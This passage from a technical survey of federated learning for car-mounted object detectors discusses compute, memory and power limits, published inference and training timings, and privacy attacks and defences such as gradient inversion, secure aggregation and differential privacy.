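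The benchmark has two modes. In single stream, the computer receives each frame as soon as it finishes the previous one. In constant stream, frames arrive at a fixed rate, 15 per second for the 2D detector and 12 for a 3D detector that processes six camera images together. *Benchmark Suite Results*, from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, lists 6,636 frames for a single-stream test and 100,000 for constant stream. With 6,636 frames, the single-stream result depends on only the six or seven slowest.

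Crowded scenes tend to take longer to process because the detector proposes more boxes for the clean-up step to compare. Comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and almost 500,000 for 1,000. A speed test on empty roads would therefore miss some of the slowest frames, which tend to occur where there are many pedestrians. Detectors such as DETR avoid this problem because they don't need the clean-up step.

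Engineers often speed up a finished detector through quantization, which stores its weights in fewer bits. This can make the detector less accurate, so the benchmark requires the 2D detector to keep 99.9% of its original accuracy. Shojaei and colleagues note that carmakers would retrain the detector with the less precise weights to recover accuracy. In a federation, that retraining requires suitable images on the server or extra rounds on the clients. The company also has to measure the quantized detector's speed and accuracy, because the cars will run that version.

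### Published inference speeds

Quéméneur and Cherkaoui timed four versions of YOLOv7 on a V100, a data-centre chip, processing one image at a time. The last column is calculated for a six-camera car, like those that recorded nuImages, assuming the chip processes the cameras' images one after another.

| Detector | Frames per second, nuImages | Time per image | Six images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | 201 | 5.0 ms | 30 ms |
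| YOLOv7 | 138 | 7.2 ms | 43 ms |
| YOLOv7-X | 113 | 8.8 ms | 53 ms |
| YOLOv7-W6 | 92 | 10.9 ms | 65 ms |

The detectors ran somewhat faster on KITTI, at 142 frames per second for the standard YOLOv7 and 208 for the tiny version. All these speeds are averages for the network alone, excluding pre-processing, such as resizing the image, and the removal of overlapping boxes. With six cameras at 15 frames per second, YOLOv7-W6 would leave only 2 ms for these two steps. Its designers intended it for cloud computers and the tiny version for small devices. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui didn't use TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up finished networks, which might have increased these speeds.

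*Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* gives much shorter times. In that study, Cherukuri and colleagues report 0.4 to 3.1 ms per image on an H100, a newer data-centre chip. These figures appear to be averages over batches of 32 images, so they don't show how long a single frame takes. If a batch of $B$ images takes $T_B$, the average per image is $T_B/B$, but the results aren't ready until the computer has processed the whole batch. If one camera supplies the images at intervals of $\Delta t$, the first image also has to wait for the others:

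$$\text{delay of the first image} = (B-1)\,\Delta t + T_B$$

For YOLOv8 on BDD100K at 640 pixels, the reported average is 1.6 ms per image, so a batch of 32 takes 51 ms. A driving program would process each frame on its own, because collecting 32 frames at 15 frames per second takes another 2.07 seconds. The result for the first frame would arrive 2.1 seconds late, after a car at 30 m/s had traveled 64 m. Processing a single frame on the H100 probably takes between 1.6 and 51 ms, but the average isn't enough to give a narrower range.

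Timings of the same network in *FedADAS*, the study of yawning drivers, support this reading. The largest version of YOLO11 took 16 ms per image there on an A100, the H100's predecessor, while Cherukuri and colleagues report 1.2 to 1.7 ms for that version at the same image size. A newer chip alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference.

The number of weights is also a poor guide to speed. In the H100 tests, YOLOv5, which has 155 million weights, was always faster than the other models, while YOLOv11, which has 57 million, was always the slowest. The number of layers, the type of calculation and the amount of data moving through memory all affect speed.

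*FedADAS* also includes inference times for YOLO11 on NVIDIA's small Jetson boards:

| Detector | A100 | Jetson AGX Orin | Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n (smallest) | 9.5 ms | 24.3 ms | 35.7 ms |
| YOLO11x (largest) | 16.0 ms | 44.8 ms | 153.1 ms |

These networks were detecting yawns, not road users, but they should take about as long on a street image of the same size. On the AGX Orin, YOLO11x can keep up with one camera at 15 frames per second. It would take 269 ms to process six images one after another, and even YOLO11n would take 146 ms. Processing the six images together or using optimized software would reduce these times, but a company would have to measure by how much.

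Some models are too slow even for one camera. *RoadFed* (2025) describes a road-hazard model that combines images and text, and that took 194 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin and 375 ms on the smaller Orin NX. A car at 30 m/s travels about 6 m in 194 ms and 11 m in 375 ms. The model runs on nearby servers instead of in the cars, and it may be fast enough to warn drivers approaching a hazard, but not for emergency braking.

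### Memory, power and time for training

Training needs much more memory than inference because the program has to store the layers' outputs for every image in the batch until it has calculated the weight changes. Cherukuri and colleagues measured how much memory each detector needed on the H100. The table gives their results in GB, counting 1,024 MB as one GB:

| Detector | Weights | 320 px, batch of 32 | 640 px, batch of 32 | 960 px, batch of 32 | 960 px, batch of 4 |
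|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 155 million | 8.9 | 27.1 | 57.3 | 10.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 68 million | 7.5 | 23.0 | 49.7 | 8.1 |
| YOLOv11 | 57 million | 10.1 | 29.9 | 65.8 | 9.8 |

YOLOv11 has the fewest weights but needs the most memory in every column except the last. At 32 bits each, its weights take only about 0.2 GB, so most of the memory holds layer outputs and other temporary data. Sending fewer weights to the server, for example with low-rank adapters, therefore may not reduce training memory much. Freezing the backbone, as Sun and colleagues did, can help more, because the program no longer has to store the backbone's layer outputs.

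If a car has little memory, it may be better to use smaller batches than smaller images. YOLOv8 needed 8.1 GB with 960-pixel images in batches of 4, compared with 23 GB for 640-pixel images in batches of 32. The setup with larger images also scored slightly higher on BDD100K, with an mAP@0.5 of 62.9 against 61.5. However, ten rounds took 2,488 seconds instead of 936.

Deformable DETR used 93 GB of memory on KITTI with batches of 32, and 85 GB on BDD100K with batches of 16. Federated training on BDD100K took more than 72 hours, so the researchers ran no further tests with it after comparing day and night.

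The H100 drew 325 to 375 watts while training the YOLO detectors, depending on the version. With 320-pixel images, the draw fell to 250 to 280 watts. For the client with the most data, ten rounds of FedAvg at 640 pixels took 936 to 1,020 seconds, or about a minute and a half per round. FedProx took 15% to 18% longer because of its extra penalty. Ten rounds of YOLOv8 used about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, but a slower computer could use more energy because it would run longer.

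### What automotive computers offer

NVIDIA (2025) lists 64 GB of memory and a power draw of 350 watts for the development kit of DRIVE AGX Thor, its newest computer for self-driving cars. The whole kit uses about as much power as the H100 alone did during training. If the driving software left enough memory free, the kit could hold every YOLO run in the table except YOLOv11 at 960 pixels with a batch of 32, which needs slightly more than 64 GB. Deformable DETR wouldn't fit at the batch sizes above.

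Advertised chip speeds also need to be adjusted downward for training, because manufacturers usually quote the speed of low-precision calculations. Thor's figure of 1,000 trillion operations per second is for 8-bit integers, which suit inference, whereas training normally uses 16- or 32-bit numbers. For the older DRIVE AGX Orin, NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists 254 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but only 5.2 trillion at 32 bits.

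The YOLOv8 model in the H100 tests needs about 258 billion operations to process one 640-pixel image. Training on the image takes about three times as many, or 775 billion, so Orin would need at least about 0.15 seconds per image at 32 bits. With 1,120 images and five local epochs, as in the KITTI tests by Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, a round would take at least 14 minutes. The round would probably take longer because real programs don't reach a chip's maximum speed, although 16-bit calculations could shorten it.

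Many cars will have less capable computers. Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) write in *FLAD* that vehicle platforms can have less than 12 GB of memory available. They also cite research in which training small models was up to 160 times slower on mobile devices than on servers. If training YOLOv8 were also 160 times slower, a round that takes 94 seconds on the H100 would take more than four hours.

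Older cars in the fleet make real-time limits harder to meet because their computers are slower. Shojaei and colleagues put the lifespan of passenger cars at 9 to 23 years. NVIDIA's car computers went from 24 trillion operations per second in 2016 to 1,000 trillion in 2024, though the two figures may be for different numerical precisions. FedAvg requires every client to use the same model architecture, so the oldest computers limit the choice of detector for the whole federation. A company can avoid this by running a separate federation for each hardware generation or by using knowledge distillation between generations.

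### Detectors trained on embedded boards

In *AutoFed*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a vehicle detector on several Jetson TX2 boards, using lidar and radar data instead of camera images. Each of the 20 clients trained for five local epochs per round on 2,000 samples from a car driven around Oxford. The detector needed about 3 billion operations per sample, roughly an eightieth of what YOLOv8 needed per image in the H100 tests.

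AutoFed reached an AP of 0.71 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.68 for FedAvg. It reached its final accuracy after about 10 rounds, while the other methods needed more than 20. The evaluation shows that small boards can train a vehicle detector, but it reports training length in rounds rather than minutes, so it is unclear whether a car could finish a round overnight. It also gives no power or memory figures.

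Part of the boards' work was also wasted, because all 20 clients trained in every round but the server kept only the 40% whose models were most similar. In a real fleet, 60% of the cars would spend energy on updates that the server discards. Choosing the cars before training would avoid this, but the server would have no updates to compare.

The training times in *FedADAS* are more informative. On the Jetson AGX Orin, an epoch took 41 minutes for YOLO11n and 308 minutes for YOLO11x. On the Nano, YOLO11n took 86 minutes and YOLO11x took almost 13 hours, with limited memory restricting YOLO11x to two images at a time. On the AGX Orin, YOLO11x took 1.8 times as long as YOLO11n for inference but 7.4 times as long for training. A detector that is fast enough for driving may therefore be too slow to train in the car.

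A chip that can train a detector has enough memory to run it, but is not necessarily fast enough. Cherukuri and colleagues assume that any such chip can run the detector, but the Nano, which could train YOLO11x, took 153 ms to process a single image, more than twice the 67 ms available at 15 frames per second.

The federated part of *FedADAS* used much smaller networks that only decided whether a driver was yawning. A round took 5 to 7 seconds on the AGX Orin and 10 to 15 seconds on the Nano, including knowledge distillation. Each client had data from only one driver, which helps explain why a round took seconds while an epoch in the separate speed tests took minutes. These times are encouraging for monitoring drivers but don't apply to detecting objects on the road.

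Xiang and colleagues instead divide a model among several nearby vehicles. Each vehicle computes some of the layers and passes the result to the next, and the vehicles take turns supplying the training data. On a test system with Jetson boards, the method processed data 70% as fast as centralized training. But it needs a steady connection between vehicles, which may drive out of range before a round ends. It also sends intermediate results computed from one car's images to other cars, so the company would have to check what those results reveal.

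AutoFed and *FedADAS* both used recorded public data, so neither tested what happens when training shares a computer with the software that drives the car. Cherukuri and colleagues chose simulation because safety, regulations and cost limit tests in real vehicles. Sweden's Federated Fleet Learning project planned to run training and driving software on the same computer, but the descriptions of the project give no results.

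### When a car could train

The table compares three possible times for training, assuming that the computer draws 350 watts and that an electric car uses 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 km.

| | While driving | Parked and unplugged | Parked and charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Busy with driving | Mostly free | Mostly free |
| Energy for one hour of training | 2 km of range | 2 km of range | Comes from the grid |
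| Cooling | Already in use | Drains the battery | Can use grid power |
| Time available | About an hour a day for a commuter | Long, but may end at any moment | Often a whole night at home, less at a fast charger |

Training while driving has the most serious disadvantage because it can slow down the detector. During local training, the H100 was 85% to 95% busy. On a car's computer, a camera frame might have to wait for a training step to finish, which could make the slowest frames much slower with little effect on the average processing time. The extra heat could also force the chip to slow down.

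One solution is to reserve part of the chip for driving. NVIDIA offers this on Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, by dividing the graphics processor into isolated parts. Critical software then runs at a more predictable speed, but it can't use the part set aside for training. Both parts still share a power supply and cooling system, so engineers would have to measure how long the slowest frames take to process while training runs at full load. NVIDIA states that its DRIVE AGX Thor supports applications rated up to ASIL D, the strictest level of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, but that doesn't by itself show that a training program can safely run alongside the driving software.

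Training while parked avoids this conflict, but it needs energy and cooling. Eight hours of training at 350 watts would use 2.8 kilowatt-hours, about 16 km of an electric car's range. The same load would drain a petrol car's 0.7 kilowatt-hour starter battery in two hours. NVIDIA rates the in-vehicle version of its Thor development kit for 0 to 45 °C, and a parked car can get hotter than that in the sun or colder on a winter night. A production computer would need a wider range.

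Charging at home is therefore the most practical time to train, and it could work like this:

1. While driving, the car selects and stores images but doesn't train.
2. Once it is charging and connected to Wi-Fi, it downloads the shared model and checks the temperature and the time available.
3. It trains and saves its progress every few minutes. If someone unlocks the car, training stops and frees the memory before the driving software starts.
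4. It uploads the update when training is complete. The released detector stays in use until the company approves a new one.

Cars with slower computers may not finish as many epochs by morning. The server can give them less work, as Xiang and colleagues suggest, but it then has to account for the different numbers of training steps when it combines the updates. Relying on home charging, like relying on home Wi-Fi, also leaves out many cars that park on the street.

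## Protecting the private information in model updates

A car's images can leak through its model updates even if the images never leave the car, because the weight changes depend on its training data. Different observers see different parts of the exchange, and each protection works against only some observers.

| Observer | What they see | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the network | Traffic between car and server | Encryption in transit |
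| Curious server, which follows the rules but analyses what it receives | Every car's update in every round | Secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption, noise added in the car |
| Malicious server, which also alters the model or the procedure | Updates from a model built to leak | Checks by the client, noise added in the car |
| Another client | The shared model in every round | Many clients per round, differential privacy |
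| Holder of the finished detector | Its weights, or only its outputs | Differential privacy |

In a small federation, one client can learn a lot about another. If there are two clients with equal amounts of data, either can recover the other's exact update by doubling the change in the shared model and subtracting its own update. On NVIDIA's cross-border platform, each data centre receives the model that the other has just trained, so it doesn't need to do this calculation.

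### How an update can reveal an image

Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of each weight's change. If a client takes a single step of plain gradient descent, its update is the gradient scaled by the learning rate, so the server can work out the gradient. In gradient inversion, an attacker uses the gradient to reconstruct the training image.

The simplest case is a single artificial neuron that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. If the loss changes at a rate $e$ with the neuron's output, the gradient is $e$ times the pixel value for each weight and $e$ for the bias. If an image has two pixels, 0.2 and 0.7, and $e$ is 0.5, the gradients are 0.10 and 0.35 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers both pixels exactly. When the gradients are averaged with those of a second image,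 with pixels 0.8 and 0.1 and $e = -0.3$, they become −0.07, 0.16 and 0.1. The same division then gives −0.7 and 1.6, which match neither image.

A detector has many layers, so division doesn't work and the attacker has to search instead. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient that this guess would produce, compares it with the real one and adjusts the pixels:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \left[1 - \frac{\langle g(x), g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}\right] + \lambda\,R(x)$$

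Here $g^*$ is the client's gradient and $g(x)$ is the gradient for the guess $x$. The fraction equals 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. The term $R(x)$ penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, because photographs are smoother than noise.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that this search needs few assumptions but works poorly on large batches, high-resolution images, well-trained models and updates from several local steps. They also derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the number of pixels in the batch. The bound is weaker evidence than the experiments because it assumes a search landscape with a single valley, and because the total error would grow at that rate even if the error per pixel stayed the same.

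Membership inference has the narrower aim of finding out whether the training data included a particular image. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined it in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* for attackers who can only query the finished model. A model tends to behave differently on examples it trained on, and the attacker trains a second model to recognise the difference. Park and Kang (2020) extended the attack to one-stage and two-stage detectors in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*. They drew the predicted boxes on an empty image and classified the drawing. The attacker already has the image being tested, but a successful attack could still show that a certain car had passed a certain house, if the attacker knows whose data went into the model.

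### Gradient inversion on object detectors

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) ran what they believe is the first test of gradient inversion on object detectors. The attacker is a server that inspects each client's update but doesn't alter the model. To make the attack easier, they had the client train on one image for one step, gave the server the correct classes and boxes, and searched for vulnerable images instead of using typical ones.

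The attack also used the running averages in batch normalization layers. With the usual setting, a client's new running mean is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the mean of its batch. The server sent out the old mean, so it can solve for the batch mean. If the old value was 5.0 and the client returns 5.2, the batch mean was (5.2 − 4.5) / 0.1 = 7. The search can then favour images that produce this value.

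To check that the attack was strong enough, the researchers first tried it on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with batches of 16 tiny images. The attack recovered recognisable content from one version of the network but not from another with its layers in a different order. Using the exact batch statistics raised the structural similarity to the real images (SSIM, where 1 means identical) from 0.030 to 0.054. Because both values are low, the researchers also judged the reconstructions by eye.

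They then attacked three detectors on COCO images: YOLOv8-nano (the smallest YOLOv8), the one-stage detector RetinaNet, and DETR. In training mode, where batch normalization uses the current batch, the attack recovered only noise or vague colour from all three. In inference mode, where the layers use stored averages, it recovered a faint but visible picture from YOLOv8-nano but still failed on the other two.

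A failed search might only mean that the attacker searched badly. The researchers therefore moved step by step from noise to the real image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. The table shows how often the best random step matched the client's gradient better than the step towards the real image:

| Detector | Training mode | Inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 |
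| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the direction of the real image were no better than a random one, the best of ten random steps would beat it 10 times out of 11, a rate of 0.91. The training-mode results are all close to that rate, so the gradient gave the search almost no useful direction. RetinaNet's 0.68 comes from a region near the real image where the gradient did point toward it. An attacker who already had a good guess at the image might do better there.

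YOLOv8 normally trains with active batch normalization, but a company might freeze those layers to avoid averaging statistics from day and night. The layers would then run in inference mode, which leaves the detector vulnerable, at least for updates from a single image. Keeping the layers' statistics on the client, as FedBN does, doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can estimate them from other images. On ResNet-18, such estimates worked better than the shared running averages that earlier attacks had used.

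Valadi and colleagues also tested five modern image classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels. Only Swin-T revealed part of its training image, and when the batch contained a second image, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise. They conclude that such reconstruction is improbable in modern configurations with a curious server.

That conclusion seems sound for ordinary detector training. A KITTI client in the FedPylot experiments took about 175 steps per round on batches of 32 images, and the resulting update is far harder to invert than one from a single step on one image. But the evidence is narrow, because each setting had a single target image, and the only YOLO model tested was the smallest and started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout, which makes federated-learning software and so has an interest in the result, though the attack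 code is public.

### Attacks with more help

A malicious server can get around the mixing of images by changing the model. For example, it can insert a wide layer in which some neurons respond to only one image in the batch. Each of those neurons behaves like the single neuron above, so division recovers its image. Guo and colleagues found that attacks that alter the architecture produce high-quality images whatever the batch size, resolution or number of local steps, while attacks that alter only the weights produce images of medium quality.

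They consider these attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes, and recommend that clients check every model they receive. Such checks are realistic between companies, whose engineers can compare the model with an agreed design. In a fleet of customers' cars, the manufacturer usually writes the client software as well as running the server, so it would be checking itself. An outside body would have to approve the architecture and the training program, and the car would have to reject anything else.

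*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a server can gain with smaller changes. The attack targets vision transformers that clients adapted with low-rank matrices, the method that reduces traffic by training fewer weights. The server chooses an architecture with extra trainable values that encode where each part of the image belongs. It also has an image generator trained on pictures similar to the client's, so it can limit its search to realistic images.

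With one image and one step, the extra values raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) on CIFAR-10 from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels. The typical pixel error therefore fell from about 16% of the brightness range to 5%. On 64-pixel pictures of cars, PSNR rose from 9.0 to 20.8, and the researchers could recognise individual cars. Reducing the rank to 16 didn't prevent the attack, so low-rank adapters shouldn't count as a privacy measure.

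The result doesn't contradict the detector study, because the conditions differ in almost every respect:

| | Detector study | Adapter study |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Uses the ordinary model | Adds values that reveal positions |
| Knowledge of the images | Labels, smoothness, normalization statistics | Labels and a generator trained on similar images |
| Task | Detecting several objects | Classifying the whole image |
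| Images | Everyday photographs from COCO | 32 to 128 pixels wide |
| Batch size | 1 | 1 to 32 |

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest but curious because it announces the architecture and the extra values improve accuracy, but Valadi and colleagues rule out any change to the model. A real carmaker chooses the architecture and owns many street images for training a generator, so it has two of the advantages that the detector study left out.

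Mixing several images in one update also helped protect the client here. When each client trained on 16 images in batches of four or eight before sending its update, PSNR fell to between 13.1 and 13.6, a typical error of about 22%. Extra local steps on the same images didn't help, since PSNR was 13.1 after two steps and 13.6 after eight. No one has yet shown that the attack works on a detector at 640 pixels. Until someone tests this, the negative result is evidence only about curious servers with ordinary models.

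### Encryption in transit

Encryption in transit protects updates from eavesdroppers. In FedPylot, Quéméneur and Cherkaoui encrypt the weights with AES, a fast symmetric cipher, using a 256-bit key, and protect that key on its way to the clients with RSA, a slower public-key method. Each encrypted message needs a 12-byte random value and a 16-byte tag that reveals tampering, which are negligible additions to a 75 MB update. They found that encryption added little computing time compared with training.

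The server decrypts every client's update, so the encryption doesn't protect updates from the server, and the researchers recommend it only where that is acceptable. Their published procedure also gives all clients the same symmetric key in a given round, so one client could decrypt another's update if it intercepted the traffic. A separate key for each client would prevent this with little overhead.

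### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a common version, each pair of cars shares a secret random number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose the updates from cars A, B and C would change a weight by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.7. A and B share the number 5.3, A and C share −2.1, and B and C share 8.4.

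| Car | Change | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | + 5.3 − 2.1 | 3.3 |
| B | −0.1 | − 5.3 + 8.4 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.7 | + 2.1 − 8.4 | −5.6 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The masks cancel when the server adds the masked values, so it gets the correct sum. For FedAvg, each car multiplies its change by its number of images before adding the mask. Real protocols also use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value looks completely random.

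If a car drops out after the cars have agreed on masks, its masks no longer cancel. The remaining cars then have to help the server remove them, which takes extra messages and is a burden in a fleet with poor connections. The method also conflicts with some techniques from earlier sections. A server can't add sparse updates efficiently if every car chooses different weights to send, and asynchronous aggregation leaves no group whose masks could cancel. Hiding individual updates also makes faulty ones harder to find.

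Even with secure aggregation, the sum of the updates can leak private information. With two clients, each can recover the other's update, and a server that controls all but one of the clients can isolate the remaining client's update. Badiya and colleagues report that their reconstructions remained good under secure aggregation, although their method's advantage shrank when a gradient combined 16 or 32 images. A fleet should therefore set a minimum number of cars per round and prevent the server from creating fake clients.

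The three-server method that Yuca and colleagues used for traffic signs also hides individual updates. With two clients, it took 20 seconds when each client created its own random-looking shares and 19 minutes when the servers had to prepare the random numbers. Both versions assume that the servers follow the procedure and that no two of them collude. The strictest version, which tolerates two dishonest servers, took 104 minutes and generated 286 GB of preparatory traffic. Accuracy stayed about the same, apart from small rounding effects.

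YOLOv7 has about 22 times as many weights as the network in that test. If time grew in proportion, the fastest version would take 7.5 minutes with two clients and 28 minutes with ten. Those times are acceptable for a round between data centres, or for cars that train overnight. By the same estimate, the strictest version would need 38 hours and 6.3 TB with only two clients. The test machines had two processor cores each, so more powerful servers would reduce the time.

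### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add encrypted updates without decrypting them. Someone other than the server has to hold the key and decrypt the total. If the cars share one key, a single car colluding with the server can expose every other car's updates, so the key should belong to an independent party or be split among several parties.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes the extra computation and communication required by encryption as substantial. The main reason is that encrypted numbers take up much more space. In CKKS, a widely used homomorphic encryption scheme, a typical setting packs 4,096 numbers into a block of about 400 KB. At that rate, a YOLOv7 update would grow from 75 MB to about 3.6 GB, though better packing could reduce this.

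Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *SARUS*, report that CKKS is feasible in real time for cooperative perception, but they use it to protect short summaries of detected objects, so their result provides little evidence about encrypting 37 million weights per car.

### Differential privacy

Encryption and secure aggregation don't limit what someone can learn from the finished detector. Differential privacy does, by adding enough random noise that the result would look almost the same without any one participant's data. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set of outcomes $O$,

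$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions to the limit that $\varepsilon$ sets. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a car took part. If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the model can raise this probability to at most 52.5% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, to 73% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and to 99.97% with $\varepsilon = 8$. The limit holds for any attack, including future ones. It also still holds if the company later changes the model, for example by quantizing it, as long as the company doesn't use the private data again.

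What the guarantee protects depends on whether "neighbouring" datasets are defined as differing by one image or by everything from one client. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the second definition, which protects all of a car's data. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (2025) covers both, under the names sample-level and user-level differential privacy.

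To protect a whole car, the server first has to limit how much one car can change the model. Clipping does this by shortening any update $\Delta_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The server then adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of cars, $m$:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right]$$

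This version weights all cars equally, so that a car with many images doesn't gain extra influence.

For a detector with 37 million weights, a clipping length of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 per weight, the noise has a length of about $\sqrt{37{,}000{,}000} \approx 6{,}100$. Averaging reduces this to about 610 with 10 cars and 0.6 with 10,000, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1. Comparing these lengths somewhat overstates the damage, because the noise spreads over 37 million directions and only a tiny part of it points along the useful update. Noise of length 610 would still wreck the detector. Training only 370,000 weights, for example with low-rank adapters, would make the noise ten times shorter.

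The same noise gives a car an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.4 for one round, with $\delta$ at 0.00001. If the car takes part in 30 rounds, $\varepsilon$ rises to about 38, which is useless as a guarantee. Random selection helps. If each car has a 1% chance of taking part and nobody outside the system knows which ones did, the formula for random sampling lowers the one-round value:

$$\varepsilon = \ln\bigl(1 + 0.01\,(e^{4.4} - 1)\bigr) \approx 0.59$$

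But in a round with 100 of 10,000 cars, the noise has length 61 instead of 0.6. The calculation also assumes that the server chooses cars at random, whereas real cars take part when they are parked, charging and online.

If the server adds the noise, it sees the updates first, so the cars have to trust it. In local differential privacy, each car adds the full noise itself and needs no trusted server, but with 10,000 cars the noise in the average has length 61. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) combines two protections to avoid this choice. Each car could add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and secure aggregation would hide the updates until their sum contained the full amount of noise. The noise in the average would then have length 0.6 again, if enough cars finished the round and added their share.

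### What the noise costs in accuracy

Measurements on driving data are scarce. Alshammari, Abubakar and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning-based Semantic Segmentation for Lane and Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained on simulated street scenes with ten clients and tried three values of $\varepsilon$:

| Measure | $\varepsilon = 1.0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
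|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Pixel accuracy | 89.2% | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Strengthening the privacy guarantee from 1.0 to 0.1 lowered mean IoU by 4.1 points. The comparison has no run without noise, so it doesn't show the total drop caused by the privacy protection.

The drop in accuracy is surprisingly small for so few clients. Protecting a whole client at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a single round, with the same $\delta$, would take about 30 times the noise in the example above. The study's definition covers only one data element, which can need less noise, but its noise formula has no clipping step. Without a limit on how much one element can change the weights, it isn't clear how the noise produces the stated $\varepsilon$. The main runs also list $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but reach 88.7% accuracy, not 86.5%. These figures are therefore weak evidence that a fleet can have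 strong privacy with little loss of accuracy.

Older results from image classification show a much larger loss of accuracy. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022) reports 47.9% accuracy for a ResNet-18 with differential privacy and 75% without it. Adding the noise without tuning the settings gave an accuracy near zero. Methods have improved since then, but a detector also has to place boxes around small objects, so its loss of accuracy may not be smaller.

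Ren and Zhang explain why longer training doesn't undo the harm from added noise. In their analysis of a simple, bowl-shaped loss function, the bound on the remaining gap is proportional to the learning rate, the square of the noise level and the square of the clipping length. As the model approaches its best weights, the true gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't. A lower learning rate reduces the gap, but training then needs more rounds, and each round adds to $\varepsilon$. Their own method adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, which preserves the useful direction. They designed it to resist gradient inversion, a known attack, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound that covers all attacks.

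Badiya and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they tested defences. Clipping alone barely affected their attack, lowering the SSIM from 0.79 to 0.77. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it to 0.31, and 0.1 lowered it to 0.03, but stronger noise also made the trained model less accurate.

A company can lose less accuracy by protecting less of the data. *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (Durmaz, Schuchardt et al., 2026) protects one rectangular area of one image, such as a number plate. Training often uses random crops, and a crop that misses the plate can't reveal it. For example, if the plate is 50 pixels wide and near the centre of a 2,048 by 1,024 image, a random 512 by 512 crop includes part of it about 36% of the time, so the same noise gives a stronger guarantee for the plate. The paper reports a better balance of privacy and accuracy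 in centralized segmentation of street scenes, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the image or the same plate in other images.

### Checking a privacy claim

Many papers call a method private because the images stay on the client. A stronger claim should come with the following details:

1. The values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the whole training process, including any runs used to choose settings. An $\varepsilon$ for a single round is not enough.
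2. The unit of protection. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one image and a car contributes 300, the simple rule for groups gives 30 for the car.
3. The clipping length and the amount of noise, so that others can recalculate $\varepsilon$.
4. The party that adds the noise, and everything else the client sends. Label counts or the squared weight changes in the traffic-sign study can reveal information that the protected update hides.
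5. The accuracy of the same federated training without noise, preferably for each class.

FedPylot's encryption and the three-server system have no $\varepsilon$ because they control who can read the updates but don't limit what the finished model reveals. The street-scene study with ten clients reports an $\varepsilon$ but defines it for a single data element.

Even a guarantee that covers all of a car's data can leave pedestrians poorly protected. A pedestrian who walks the same street every day may appear in the images of 20 cars. With $\varepsilon = 1$ per car, the simple group rule gives that pedestrian an $\varepsilon$ of 20, which is practically no protection. Blurring faces before training would help, but no noise level protects drivers and passers-by equally well.

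## Guarding against faulty and malicious vehicles

In FedAvg, the server averages whatever updates arrive, so a single car can shift the shared model by any amount with one bad update. Every car in the federation then receives the altered model. The server also relies on each car to report its number of images, and a car that overstates this number gains influence.

### Faults, general damage and hidden triggers

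A car can send a harmful update by accident. *ASMR* (2025) separates malicious clients from unreliable ones, which have broken devices, transmission errors or faulty image acquisition. If a car creates its labels by projecting lidar detections onto the camera image, a slight shift in the camera will misplace every box. A training job can also fail completely, which *Don't Reach for the Stars* (2025) simulates with a client that returns random weights.

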